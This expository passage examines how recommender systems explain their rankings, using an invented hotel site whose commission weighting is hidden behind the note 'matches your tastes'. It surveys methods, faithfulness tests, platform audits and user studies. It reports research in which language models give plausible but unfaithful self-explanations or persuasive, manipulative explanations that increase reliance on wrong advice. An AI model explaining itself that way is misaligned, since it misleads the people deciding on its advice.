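The software *monitors* the car's position and the controller's answers. It *analyses* these data to detect when somebody needs an explanation, either because the driver asks for one or because the system has done something unusual. To *build* the explanation, it looks up the cause in an explanation model, which links events to the system's reactions. Finally, it *explains* the cause in a form that suits the driver. The two causes here are that a car is coming the other way and an emergency vehicle has registered behind it.

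Blumreiter and colleagues describe two kinds of explanation model. The first is a tree with "Vehicle stops" at the top and possible reasons below, each with a condition to check and a sentence to display. Engineers write the tree by hand and make few changes to the system. But the tree covers only the situations they thought of, and if someone changes the controller and doesn't update the tree, drivers will keep getting the old reasons. The second kind attaches a reason to each rule that describes the system's behaviour. The same rules can also run the system, which makes a mismatch between the reasons and the behaviour less likely.

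The hotel site could go through the four steps like this:

| Step | What the site does for the search with hotels A, B and C |
|---|---|
| Monitor | Logs the ratings, the weights and the order displayed |
| Analyse | Ranks the hotels again without commission, gets a different first hotel, and concludes that this page needs a note |
| Build | Records that hotel A is first, that commission made the difference, and that hotel B would otherwise be first |
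| Explain | Turns the record into a short sentence beside hotel A |

*From Specification Models to Explanation Models* (2022) explains that the last two steps are separate because different people may need different explanations of the same thing. The record used to write the traveller's sentence could also be used to make a table of scores for an auditor. The separation also makes errors easier to find, because testers can compare the record with the ranking and then the sentence with the record.

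### Methods of finding the reason

Producing an explanation is easy on the invented site because its formula has three factors. Engineers have several methods for more complicated systems, and all of them can produce a reason that sounds plausible but is wrong, or one that is true but irrelevant.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | A misleading result for hotel A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the model | The formula and the ratings | The exact contribution of each factor | "It matches your tastes" |
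| LIME or SHAP | The model and many altered inputs | An estimated contribution for each input | The same, if the engineer picks an unsuitable point of comparison |
| Counterfactual search | The model and a list of permitted changes | A change that would alter the result | "You once stayed at a similar hotel" |
| Language model | Reviews, facts about the hotel, or the output of another method | A sentence | "Guests love the quiet rooms" |

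#### Models simple enough to read

Match contributes more to hotel A's score (0.30) than any other factor, but it contributes even more to hotel B's (0.40), so it cannot be why hotel A is ahead. An engineer who explains the ranking by citing the largest number in hotel A's score will mislead the traveller, even though the arithmetic is correct.

A readable formula can also have unreadable inputs. The formula shows that hotel B's match rating of 0.8 adds 0.40 to its score, but if a neural network produced that rating, nobody can tell by reading the network why it is 0.8 rather than 0.6.

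#### LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output, without requiring anyone to understand the model. LIME makes many slightly changed versions of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the versions closest to the original. The formula describes the model's behaviour only for inputs close to the original. Alkhateeb and Solaiman (2025) write in *Context-Aware Visualization for Explainable AI Recommendations in Social Media* that LIME can be sensitive to which versions it samples, so its explanations may be inconsistent.

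SHAP borrows a method from game theory for dividing a payment fairly among the members of a team. It starts from a baseline input, replaces the baseline values with the real ones in every possible order, and averages the change in the output that each replacement causes. For a weighted sum like the hotel formula, the result is simple:

contribution = weight × (rating − baseline rating)

The choice of baseline makes a big difference. This table shows the contributions to hotel A's score for three baselines.

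| Baseline | Match | Value | Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hotel with ratings of zero | +0.30 | +0.15 | +0.20 |
| The average of the three hotels | −0.02 | −0.05 | +0.11 |
| Hotel B | −0.10 | −0.03 | +0.16 |

With a baseline of zero, match looks like the main reason. With either of the other two baselines, commission is the only factor in hotel A's favour. The SHAP values are correct in all three rows, but each row is the answer to a different question, and a traveller who wonders why A is above B needs the last row.

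*Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration* (Barkan, Schein and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with films and music. A user who has never watched or listened to anything is a natural baseline, but hardly any real user is like that, and recommenders also learn from what people have *not* chosen. The paper's method, SPINRec, instead uses the histories of several real users as baselines. It gradually changes each one into the target user's history and credits each item with its effect on the score during the change. It then keeps the explanation that does best on a test of faithfulness.

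SHAP also takes a lot of computing. Each additional input doubles the number of combinations, so three inputs have eight, while a history of 50 bookings has more than a quadrillion. *Why This, Not That?* (Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts each user's items into ten clusters before applying SHAP. This makes the calculation feasible, but an item that had no effect can get credit for the effect of other items in its cluster.

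#### Counterfactual explanations

Hotel A would lose first place with a commission rating below 0.85, and an engineer can find this counterfactual with one line of algebra:

0.45 + 0.2 × commission < 0.62

Here match and value contribute 0.45 to hotel A's score, and hotel B's score is 0.62. With a neural network, software has to search for such a change.

Varasteh and colleagues built software to answer the question "Why is this item ranked above that one?" They trained a network to find items in a user's history whose removal would reverse the order. In one example, with an invented user, the recommender ranked *Alien* above *Braveheart*, and removing *Halloween*, *Forbidden Planet* and *Brazil* from the history reversed the order. The history also included *Apollo 13*, *Mission to Mars* and *War of the Worlds*. Somebody guessing at the reason might well have named these space films, but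 the network gave them much lower scores.

The researchers compared each user's top recommendation with another from the top ten, using data on films, music and Pinterest. Their best method reversed the order of the two for 77% to 92% of users across six experiments, though in one experiment an older method did better, with 86% against 78%. But the best method often had to remove many items, averaging 21 films with one recommender and 24 with the other. Few users would want to read a list that long, and the researchers suggest summarising such lists, for example as "25 Marvel action films".

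Very popular films cause another problem. A user's recommendations might change if they had never watched *Star Wars* or *Titanic*, but few people would find this a satisfying reason. When the researchers trained the network without the most popular 15% of items, the share of users it could provide an explanation for fell from 81% to 56% in one of the film experiments and from 87% to 24% in one of the music experiments. An explanation can therefore be faithful without being plausible, or vice versa.

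For some pairs of items, removing entries from the user's history doesn't change which one ranks higher. Varasteh and colleagues give the example of a recommender that puts *Barbie* above the Iranian film *A Taste of Cherry*. If it does this because *Barbie* is far more popular overall, the reason isn't in the user's history, and the system needs to give a general explanation.

The same limitation would hide the commission on the hotel site. Suppose the software can change only the traveller's past bookings when it searches for a counterfactual, and finds that without a stay at a seaside hotel, hotel A's match rating would fall from 0.6 to 0.53 while the other ratings stayed the same. Hotel A would then score 0.615 and hotel B would be first. "Hotel A is first because you stayed at the seaside hotel" is a correct counterfactual, but the software would never find the one about commission,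 because its search doesn't vary the commission.

#### Text written by a language model

Many systems that explain recommendations in sentences learn to do so from reviews. They predict what the user would write about the item and present this as the reason for recommending it. Sani, Meskin and colleagues (2025) object in *FIRE* that a review contains a customer's opinion, not the system's reasoning. On hotel data from TripAdvisor, such systems produced sentences like "the pool is nice". One repeated itself so often that the number of different sentences was only 5% of the number of explanations.

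*On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models* (Kabongo and Guigue, 2025) tested six systems on five categories of Amazon products. A language model broke each customer's review into single claims, such as that a sweater has a cute design or that it feels cheap. A second model then judged how far these claims supported each statement in the generated explanation. Average support ranged from 4% for the worst system on toys to 33% for the best one on sports goods.

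Yet the same explanations scored between 0.81 and 0.90 out of 1 on BERTScore, a common measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. Sani and colleagues show that such a high score can mean little. They turned "I loved the spacious rooms and the beautiful city view" into "The beautiful rooms and spacious city view love I", which still scored 0.94.

The low figures for support also need careful interpretation. Kabongo and Guigue compared each explanation with one customer's review, so a true statement counts as unsupported if that customer didn't mention it. A supported statement, in turn, may not be the reason for the recommendation. The test shows that the systems are bad at predicting what customers will say, which is worrying in text that customers read as fact, but it doesn't measure how faithfully the explanations reflect the ranking.

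*Rank, Don't Generate* (Guigue, 2026) proposes that a system pick statements from existing reviews instead of writing its own, which stops it from inventing claims. When systems had to choose among statements about a particular product, picking popular ones worked better on average than using the most advanced models. The statements come from real customers, but one such as "quiet rooms" may still have had no effect on how the system ranked the hotels.

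Researchers sometimes treat an explanation as faithful because what it says about the item is true. *HELM* (2026), a framework for evaluating recommenders that use language models, defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the rationale for the recommendation, but its automatic check compares the explanation with the item's listed properties. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) reports that 99.2% of its explanations correctly stated a verified fact about the product's sustainability. The researchers had instructed the language model to mention sustainability in order to influence customers, so an explanation can be accurate in this way and still be written to persuade. If the hotel site wrote "Hotel A has a verified eco-label", the explanation would pass both checks, although the formula does not use eco-labels.

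FIRE, the system that Sani and colleagues propose, tries to base its explanations on what affected the model's prediction. A language model extracts from reviews what users want and what hotels offer, and a set of decision trees predicts whether a user will like a hotel. SHAP then identifies the inputs that affected the prediction most, and a language model turns them into a sentence. For somebody who cares about exercise, the sentence might recommend a hotel for its good gym.

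This is much better than imitating reviews, but the last step, where the language model writes the explanation, can still introduce errors. FIRE picks inputs by the size of their effect, whether positive or negative, and the published algorithm does not list the direction of the effect among the model's inputs. If the hotel site explained hotel A's lead over hotel B in the same way, it would give the model commission (+0.16) and match (−0.10) without their signs, along with the fact that hotel A is first. The model might then write that hotel A is first because of its commission and because it matches the traveller's tastes, and the second reason would be false.

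Sani and colleagues report that on the TripAdvisor data, 24% of FIRE's explanations named the hotel feature that the customer's review had mentioned, compared with 22% for the best older system. On restaurant data, the older system did slightly better. These figures again measure how well the text matches reviews, the standard that Sani and colleagues reject, so they don't show how faithful FIRE's explanations are to its own predictions. FIRE also explains only its own decision trees, so a site that added it to an existing ranking model would get explanations of FIRE's predictions rather than of the site's rankings.

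When an AI assistant recommends a hotel and gives its reasons, there may be no separate ranking model. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites the argument that a language model generates such self-explanations by the same process as its answers, without access to information about how it arrived at an answer. The paper considers existing tests of faithfulness unsuitable for self-explanations, partly because language models do not always give the same answer to the same question. If a tester removes the price from the prompt and the assistant picks another hotel, the price may have mattered, or the assistant may have picked another hotel anyway. The tester would have to run both versions of the prompt many times and compare how often each hotel comes up. Asking for an explanation can also make the model's answers worse, so the assistant may behave differently when it has to explain itself.

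### Testing faithfulness

*Counterfactual Explainable Recommendation* (2021) distinguishes two ways to evaluate an explanation. User-oriented evaluation compares it with what the customer said they liked in their review of the item, while model-oriented evaluation compares it with the recommender's behaviour. Only model-oriented evaluation tests faithfulness, usually by removing the factors given in the explanation, running the system again and seeing what changes.

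#### The removal test on the hotel site

Removing match or value from the formula leaves hotel A in first place, while removing commission drops it to last. An explanation of why hotel A ranks first therefore has to mention commission.

The team has to remove the factor for every hotel. If a tester sets only hotel A's match rating to zero, the system scores hotel A as if it didn't suit the traveller at all, while hotel B still does. Any hotel would lose under those conditions, so hotel A's fall to 0.35 and last place doesn't show that "matches your tastes" is a true explanation.

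Barkan and colleagues use four measures based on removal, which they apply to the items in a user's history. The same measures work for the factors in a formula. Two of them use the score of the recommended item:

DEL = score after removing what the explanation names ÷ original score

INS = score with *only* what the explanation names ÷ original score

A faithful explanation should have a low DEL, because the score collapses without the true reasons, and a high INS, because the true reasons are nearly enough on their own. The other two use the item's position. POS@*k* is 1 if the item is still among the top *k* after the removal and 0 if it isn't, so lower is better. CDCG also falls as the item drops down the list:

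CDCG = 1 ÷ log₂(1 + position after the removal)

For hotel A, the results are:

| Factor named | DEL (lower is better) | INS (higher is better) | POS@1 (lower is better) | CDCG (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 0.54 | 0.46 | 1 | 1 |
| Value | 0.77 | 0.23 | 1 | 1 |
| Commission | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.5 |

Match is the best explanation according to DEL and INS, and commission is the best according to POS@1 and CDCG. "Because it matches your tastes" is therefore faithful to hotel A's score but not to its position. Travellers see positions, so the hotel team should specify a test based on position. If the team required only "a faithful explanation", the company could choose whichever measure suited it.

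#### How well the methods do

Barkan and colleagues compared SPINRec with eight existing methods and a simpler version of itself. In one test, they took the film that a recommender had ranked first for a user, used each method to pick the four films in the user's history that best explained the recommendation, and removed those four from the history. This table shows how often the recommended film still stayed in the top five. LXR is the older method that Varasteh and colleagues built on. The first recommender, matrix factorisation, represents each user and film as a short list of numbers. The other two, VAE and NCF, are neural networks.

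| Method | Matrix factorisation | VAE | NCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 99% | 98% | 93% |
| LIME | 95% | 94% | 82% |
| LXR | 93% | 91% | 74% |
| SPINRec | 91% | 69% | 64% |

So even with the best method, "Because you watched these four films" would usually fail the test. On music data, the best figures were lower, between 46% and 50%. SPINRec also has an advantage because it tries several explanations and keeps the one that scores best on a measure of faithfulness. But the simpler version, without the sampling of real users' histories, usually scored nearly as well.

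An explanation can be true even if it fails a removal test. Someone who has watched 100 films has probably watched many similar ones, any of which may be enough to keep the recommendation where it is. In the clearer case of the car at the roadworks, either the oncoming car or the ambulance would be enough to make the driver wait, so removing only one changes nothing, and a careless tester would conclude that neither was a reason. To avoid this mistake, testers can remove several reasons together, or use INS to check whether the named reasons would be enough on their own.

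A stricter test also removes what the recommender learned from the deleted films. In the usual test, engineers delete some films from the user's history but keep a model that was trained on them. *Counterfactually Evaluating Explanations in Recommender Systems* (2022) requires engineers to retrain the model without those films, and counts an explanation as counterfactual only if the new model no longer recommends the item. This comes closer to what "if you had not watched these films" means. But engineers must train a new model for every explanation they test, so the method is practical only for a sample of explanations.

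People's opinions can't replace these tests. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which people and language models rated explanations for film recommendations. Some explanations came from a model that had no truthful information about the user's tastes or the recommender. The raters saw three films the user had watched, the recommended film and the explanation. Among other things, they rated whether the explanation helped them understand why they saw the recommendation. With only this information, neither a person nor a language model can tell a true reason from a well-chosen false one.

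The hotel site can test every explanation before displaying it, which researchers with large recommenders can't easily do. Running the formula again without commission takes almost no time. If the company wants a language model to vary the wording, the software can check that the model's sentence names commission and the right alternative hotel, and display a fixed sentence if it doesn't.

### Audits of Facebook and TikTok

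Outsiders cannot rerun a platform's ranking with one factor removed. *FAIRY* (Ghazimatin, Saha Roy and Weikum, 2019) acknowledges this limitation. Its software uses only data the user can see to look for links between the user's own activity and a post in their feed. If Alice is puzzled by a post about making bombs, the software might tell her that her friend Bob is a friend of Charlie, who follows the topic of chemistry. The paper presents such links as plausible stand-ins for the platform's real reasons. Auditors need more than plausibility, so they look for explanations that conflict with something they can observe.

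#### Facebook's adverts

*Why am I Still Seeing This* (Castleman and Korolova, 2024) examined two Facebook tools in early 2024. "Why am I seeing this ad?" gives reasons for an advert, and "See less" lets users ask for fewer adverts on a topic. The researchers recruited 201 people, 110 for the topic of parenting and 91 for body weight control, and collected 3,868 adverts from them in three rounds about a week apart. After the first round, they asked a randomly chosen half of each group to mark "See less" for their topic.

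They also asked people who had seen no adverts on their topic to visit the websites of relevant advertisers, which probably explains why such adverts became more common in three of the four groups. The table shows the average share of adverts related to the topic, with loosely related ones counted as half.

| Topic | Group | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parenting | Marked "See less" | 16.3% | 13.9% |
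| Parenting | Did not | 13.0% | 19.1% |
| Body weight control | Marked "See less" | 3.8% | 11.4% |
| Body weight control | Did not | 2.9% | 16.1% |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.23 for parenting and 0.13 for body weight control), and Castleman and Korolova conclude that the control is ineffective. That is a little too strong, because for both topics people who used it ended up with a smaller share of such adverts than those who didn't, and with at most 22 adverts per person, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The study does show that "See less" does not come close to stopping such adverts altogether.

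Castleman and Korolova picked out adverts for things available only in a particular area, such as local events or houses for sale. Showing these to the right users must have required information about where they live or what they do. Yet 67% of the explanations for these adverts gave only generic reasons, such as being over 18 and living in the United States, while 17% mentioned an interest and 16% mentioned the user's activity. Most adverts on topics that users had asked to see less of also came with generic reasons.

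Castleman and Korolova suspect that the cause is Advantage+, a Meta tool that uses AI to choose an advert's audience. They could not confirm this, because Meta does not disclose which adverts use the tool. If they are right, many of the explanations are literally true, because the advertiser asked only for adults in the United States and Meta's model chose among them. But the explanations list only the advertiser's choices and omit how the model picked this user from some 250 million others, which is the same fault as in "matches your tastes".

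In 2023 Meta added a section on the user's activity to its advert explanations. It produces this section with machine-learning models similar to the ones that help deliver the adverts. The two sets of models may rely on similar factors, but only a removal test on the delivery models could show whether they do.

#### TikTok's videos

TikTok also gives reasons for individual videos. In an announcement quoted in Pixel Envy's *TikTok to Begin Showing Users Why a Video Was Recommended to Them*, the company said that it ranks videos by a combination of factors based on the user's activity. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou audited these explanations in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (2024). TikTok suits such audits because auditors can create accounts and know everything those accounts have done. If the app says it recommended a video because the user liked similar ones,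 but the account has never liked anything, the explanation is false. The method can't detect when an explanation cites real activity that had no effect on the ranking.

*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits were hard to reproduce and that their results held only for a short time. The 2024 results are therefore evidence about TikTok's explanations at that time and may not apply to the current ones.

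A more recent audit of TikTok's controls, *When 'For You' Isn't for You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), found that marking videos as "Not Interested" was the most effective way for an account to see less of a topic, but that the option was hard to find in the interface. When accounts stopped using it, the topic often dominated their feeds again. So the control does change the ranking, at least while people keep using it.

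#### Official audits and changes since 2024

The independent audits that the Digital Services Act requires should go deeper than outside researchers can. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examined the resulting reports, including their conclusions about the transparency of recommender systems. The reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical in their methods and conclusions, although the two platforms differ in who uses them and how. The auditors also overlooked how users experience the controls.

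It is unclear whether Meta or TikTok has made its explanations more faithful since 2024. Alkhateeb and Solaiman looked at what three platforms offered in 2025. X explained its adverts but not the posts or accounts it recommended. Instagram explained adverts, posts and its Explore page, but not its short videos (Reels) or suggested accounts. All three platforms' explanations, including Facebook's, were general and the same for everyone. Alkhateeb and Solaiman examined the apps only briefly, for a paper about another system, so their review shows which explanations existed but not whether they were true.

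To test that, auditors would need the kind of records that the hotel team's second requirement provides for. With the stored ratings and weights, an auditor could take 1,000 searches in which the site displayed a note, rank the hotels again without commission, and count how often the first hotel stayed the same, since the note would be false in each of those cases. Repeating the test on 1,000 searches without a note would show how often commission determined the order and the site did not disclose it.

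## Measuring whether users understand more and choose better

An auditor can use the stored ratings and weights to check whether the note beside hotel A is true, but only a test with people can show whether travellers understand it or choose better hotels because of it. The team first has to decide what to measure, because an explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### What a team can measure

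| Measure | What the hotel team would ask or record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Tested understanding | "Which hotel would be first if commission did not count?" | People may repeat a word from the note |
| Self-reported understanding | "I understand why hotel A is first", rated from 1 to 5 | A simple false reason can feel clearer than a true one |
| Satisfaction | "How good is this explanation?" | Short, friendly text does well whatever it leaves out |
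| Trust | "I trust this site's ranking" | More trust is harmful if the ranking does not deserve it |
| Time | Seconds between seeing the page and choosing | A fast choice may be a careless one |
| Quality of choice | Whether travellers keep to their choice once they know all the facts | Finding out what really suits somebody is slow and expensive |

Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, reviewed 100 articles with user studies and sorted their measures into six groups. They note that earlier reviews separate measures of the explanation itself, such as its completeness, from measures of its effects on people. Researchers can measure some of these effects with existing questionnaires, such as NASA-TLX, which measures how demanding people found a task.

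Requirements engineers have tried to make the choice of measures more systematic. In *How Explainable Is Your System?*, Deters, Droste and colleagues (2024) used a literature review to build a quality model with ten aspects of explainability, along with criteria and metrics that engineers can use to check whether a system meets its requirements. A team using the model still has to decide which aspects matter for its own system.

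In *From Explanation Correctness to Explanation Goodness*, Schwammberger sets a stricter standard. A good explanation must be correct and measurably help people understand, as in the definition by Leue and colleagues. Testing whether it helps people understand requires user studies, and a note that travellers like but learn nothing from would fail.

The measures can diverge on the hotel site. A traveller who reads "matches your tastes" may wrongly feel well informed. Another who learns about the commission understands more and may reasonably trust the site less. A third may understand the commission perfectly and still book hotel A because it is late and they are tired.

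*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Martens and colleagues (2025), who used a language model to turn SHAP results into short stories. General users found the stories more convincing than the bare results in 93% of cases. They also tended to understand the model's reasoning much better when tested, but how often they agreed with its decisions did not change.

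*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a test in which people used explanations to predict what an AI system would decide with one in which they made real decisions with its help. Results from the prediction test did not predict results from the decision test, and people's trust and preferences did not predict how well they decided. A prediction test still suits a requirement that travellers understand the ranking, because it measures that understanding, but a team that also wants them to choose better has to test their choices.

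### The seven aims

Tintarev and Masthoff's seven aims can conflict, so *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* stresses that anyone who evaluates an explanation has to state which aim they are testing. Transparency, for example, can raise or lower trust, depending on what users think of the workings it reveals.

In *Measuring Recommendation Explanation Quality*, Balog and Radlinski (2020) turned each aim into a statement that people could rate. The last column of this table gives shortened versions of those statements.

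| Aim | What the explanation should do | Statement about the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Explain how the system works | It helps me understand the basis of the recommendation |
| Scrutability | Let users tell the system it is wrong | It would let me say how well my tastes were understood |
| Trust | Increase users' confidence in the system | It helps me trust the recommendation |
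| Effectiveness | Help users make good decisions | It helps me judge how well I will like the film |
| Persuasiveness | Convince users to try or buy | It makes me want to watch the film |
| Efficiency | Help users decide faster | It helps me judge the film faster |
| Satisfaction | Make the system easier or more enjoyable to use | It would make it easier to pick a recommendation |

To find out how the seven aims relate, the researchers asked 240 people to describe their tastes in films. Other paid workers then recommended a film to each person and wrote an explanation designed to serve one of the aims. After a vote to pick the best explanations, the first group rated them on all seven statements, and 107 people gave valid answers. For comparison, they also rated a neutral film synopsis taken from a search engine.

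Scores for persuasiveness, trust, satisfaction, effectiveness and efficiency rose and fell together, while transparency and scrutability were more distinct. Balog and Radlinski therefore suggest that a team with little time could measure only satisfaction, transparency and scrutability.

Explanations written for a particular aim did not reliably achieve it. When people saw one film at a time, explanations written to persuade scored 2.86 out of 4 for persuasiveness, while those written to help people make a good decision scored 3.27. Explanations written to build trust scored lowest for trust. But each of these averages comes from about 30 ratings, and the pattern largely disappeared when people saw three films at once. The neutral synopsis did about as well as the best explanations on everything except transparency. It scored clearly lower there in the one-film version, so people did notice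 that a plot summary gave no reason for the recommendation.

All seven scores are opinions that people gave when they saw the recommendation, so they can't show that persuading people is nearly the same as helping them choose. Someone who likes the sound of a film will probably say both that they want to watch it and that the explanation helped them decide. All seven scores were much higher when the recommended film appealed to the person. To separate persuasion from help, researchers have to find out what people think after they have tried the item.

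### Explanations that sell and explanations that inform

An early and influential study, *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations* (2000), measured only users' interest in seeing a film. Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl asked 78 users of the film recommender MovieLens to imagine that it had recommended a film. They showed each person 21 explanations, without the film's title, and asked how likely they would be to go and see the film, on a scale from 1 to 7.

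The highest-scoring explanation, at 5.25, was a bar chart that grouped the ratings of people with similar tastes into good, neutral and bad. A statement of how often MovieLens had been right for the user came second, at 5.19. Recommendations without an explanation scored about 4.5. Some explanations scored lower than that, including the film's average rating among all users, at 3.94, so explanations can also put people off. But nobody watched a film, so the scores show how persuasive the explanations were, and the bar chart may have scored highest by making mediocre films look good.

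Bilgic and Mooney (2005), in *Explaining Recommendations*, designed a test that could detect this. Thirty-four people used a book recommender and saw three kinds of explanation: a bar chart of similar readers' ratings, keywords from the book that matched their tastes, and a list of the books they had rated that most influenced the recommendation. They rated each recommended book from the explanation alone, without seeing its title. Then they read about it on Amazon, as a substitute for reading the book itself, and rated it again. For *n* pairs of ratings, the measure is the mean difference:

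mean difference = sum of (rating from the explanation − rating after trying the item) ÷ *n*

A positive difference means the explanation led people to overrate the books. The bar chart, which was similar to the style that had won the MovieLens test, led them to do so by about three quarters of a point on a five-point scale. For the other two styles, the mean difference was about zero. Bilgic and Mooney argued that an explanation should help people make an informed judgement instead of selling them the item.

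Invented ratings can illustrate the measure. Five travellers read a note, rate a hotel from 1 to 5, stay there and rate it again. For simplicity, which note they read does not affect their experience at the hotel.

| Traveller | After the stay | After a note that sells | After a note that informs | After a vague note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
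| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Mean difference | | +1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average size of the difference | | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

For the note that sells, the differences are 3, 1, 2, 0 and 0, which average 1.2. The note that informs has a mean difference of zero, but so does the vague one, because its overestimates and underestimates cancel out. The last row, which ignores the plus and minus signs, shows that the vague note was the worst guide of the three. To address this problem, Bilgic and Mooney also checked whether the two sets of ratings were correlated, and Tintarev and Masthoff added the average size of the difference.

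#### Cameras and short films

Tintarev and Masthoff used both versions of the measure in four experiments. In the camera experiment, 47 people each rated four cameras on a seven-point scale, first from a short explanation and then after reading reviews on Amazon. Some saw a bar chart of reviewers' ratings, some saw the camera's price, brand and type, and others saw the three features they had said mattered most to them.

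| | Bar chart | Same features for everyone | Personalised features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of the difference (lower is better) | 1.77 | 1.14 | 1.88 |
| Mean difference | −0.77 | −0.78 | −1.08 |
| Rating of the explanation (1 to 7) | 2.83 | 2.38 | 3.27 |
| "No opinion" on the camera | 23.9% | 16.7% | 1.6% |

People liked the personalised explanations significantly better than the ones that were the same for everyone, but judged the cameras significantly less accurately with them. Measuring only satisfaction would therefore have favoured the explanations that led to less accurate judgements. People given personalised explanations also hardly ever declined to give an opinion, so personalisation seems to have made them more willing to judge.

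The bar chart did not lead participants to overrate the cameras, so the study only partly replicated Bilgic and Mooney's result. Participants' comments suggest this was because several of them distrusted charts based on only a few reviews or with no negative reviews, and took the chart more seriously when some reviewers disagreed.

In another experiment, 48 people watched short films instead of reading about them. Explanations that gave everyone the same kind of information had a mean difference of only −0.08, but the average size of the difference was 1.78, because positive and negative differences cancelled out in the mean. A bare statement that the film was or was not in a top-50 list had the smallest average size, at 1.09. But people who saw only that statement gave no opinion on the film in 29% of cases, and many of their other ratings were near the middle of the scale, which limits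 how wrong a rating can be. An explanation that tells people very little can therefore look better than it is on this measure, unless the team also counts the people who could not decide.

The personalised explanations were no more popular than the others this time, perhaps because participants did not know most of the actors and directors mentioned. Personalisation did not make participants' judgements significantly more accurate in any of the four experiments.

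Sharma and Cosley (2013) found the same gap between interest and enjoyment in music. In *Do Social Explanations Work?*, they showed 237 people recommended artists with explanations such as the names of friends who liked the artist. The explanations somewhat influenced how likely people thought they were to check out an artist, but that likelihood was only weakly related to how they rated the artist after listening.

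### How far explanations can shift a choice

Ratings show what people think of one item at a time, but on a results page people choose between several. Balog, Radlinski and Petrov (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of Explanation Bias*, tested whether one-sided explanations push people towards options that suit them less. For each of 129 participants, recommendation algorithms ranked unseen films by how much the participant would probably like them. Each participant then made 12 choices, each between one film from the top third of their list, one from the middle third and one from the bottom third.

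In most of the tasks, each film came with four short remarks taken from real reviews. A neutral explanation had two positive remarks and two negative ones. In the biased tasks, one randomly chosen film had three or four positive remarks, or three or four negative ones, while the other two films had neutral explanations. The researchers created the bias only by choosing which remarks to show.

| Film with the biased explanation | Chosen when the bias was positive | Chosen when all explanations were neutral | Chosen when the bias was negative |
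|---|---|---|---|
| Probably most suitable | 49% | 40% | 37% |
| In between | 42% | 28% | 30% |
| Probably least suitable | 38% | 32% | 21% |

People chose the least suitable film 38% of the time when its explanation was positive and 21% of the time when it was negative. The 38% is about as often as they chose the most suitable film with a negative explanation (32%). The margins of error are seven to nine percentage points, so the difference between 38% and 21% is unlikely to be chance, but the one between 38% and 32% could be.

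The algorithms also only estimate what suits a person. Even without explanations, people picked the film estimated to suit them best only 43% of the time. The experiment is therefore convincing evidence that selecting which true remarks to show changes people's choices, but weaker evidence of how much worse those choices become.

People may not notice that an explanation has steered them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people chose a book under different conditions, and in some of these a language model tried to persuade them. Their confidence that the book was a good fit was high in every condition and did not differ significantly between conditions. The researchers take this to mean that persuasion did not reduce how well people felt the book matched them. But people gave these answers before reading the book, when anyone misled by a sales pitch would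 also be confident. Only a rating made after reading could show whether the persuaded readers chose worse.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) cautions that people's judgements of how persuasive a message is may overestimate real persuasion, for instance because the situation is hypothetical. It therefore preferred measures of what people did or intended to do. A team that wants to know whether its note is persuasive should likewise compare what people book with and without it.

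### Empty explanations and wrong advice

An explanation can increase trust without containing any information. On the hotel site, such an empty explanation might be "Hotel A is first because our ranking system selected it for you." Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested this effect in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, using a prototype that recommended food. They divided 30 people into three groups, who got a real explanation, an empty one or none. The empty explanations produced similar levels of trust to the real ones. With so few people, the study could have missed a moderate difference between the two, so the result is preliminary.

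An empty explanation is a useful control in the team's own test. If the team compares the note about commission only with a list that has no note, any improvement in people's ratings may come from the presence of a note rather than its content. Showing a third group the empty explanation lets the team measure how much the content adds.

Trusting advice is most harmful when the advice is wrong. Marusich and colleagues asked 320 people a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a student had passed a course, and showed them a prediction by the language model GPT-4o for each one. Some people saw only the prediction, while others also saw an explanation in neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive language. The model was right in about 67% to 76% of cases, depending on the questions and its instructions.

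No style of explanation significantly changed how often people were right, but the explanations made people follow the model more, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Unplanned analyses suggested that the more persuasive explanations may also have slowed people down and made it harder to tell right predictions from wrong ones. The extremely persuasive texts contained exaggerated and manipulative language, so persuasiveness may not be the only cause.

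A small calculation shows how reliance can rise while accuracy barely changes. Suppose the advice is right 70% of the time, and people follow 75% of it whether it is right or wrong. They then answer correctly in 60% of cases:

0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.60

If an explanation makes them follow 80% of the advice, they answer correctly in 62% of cases:

0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.62

Average accuracy improves slightly, but wrong advice now misleads 80% of people instead of 75%. A team that looks only at the average will miss this, so it should include cases in which the recommendation is bad and report them separately. On the hotel site, those are searches in which hotel A comes first only because of its commission.

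Marusich and colleagues also cite two 2025 studies with similar findings. Danry and colleagues found that deliberately misleading explanations can be more persuasive than accurate ones. Steyvers and colleagues found that people tend to overestimate a language model's accuracy when it explains its answers.

### The case for persuasive explanations

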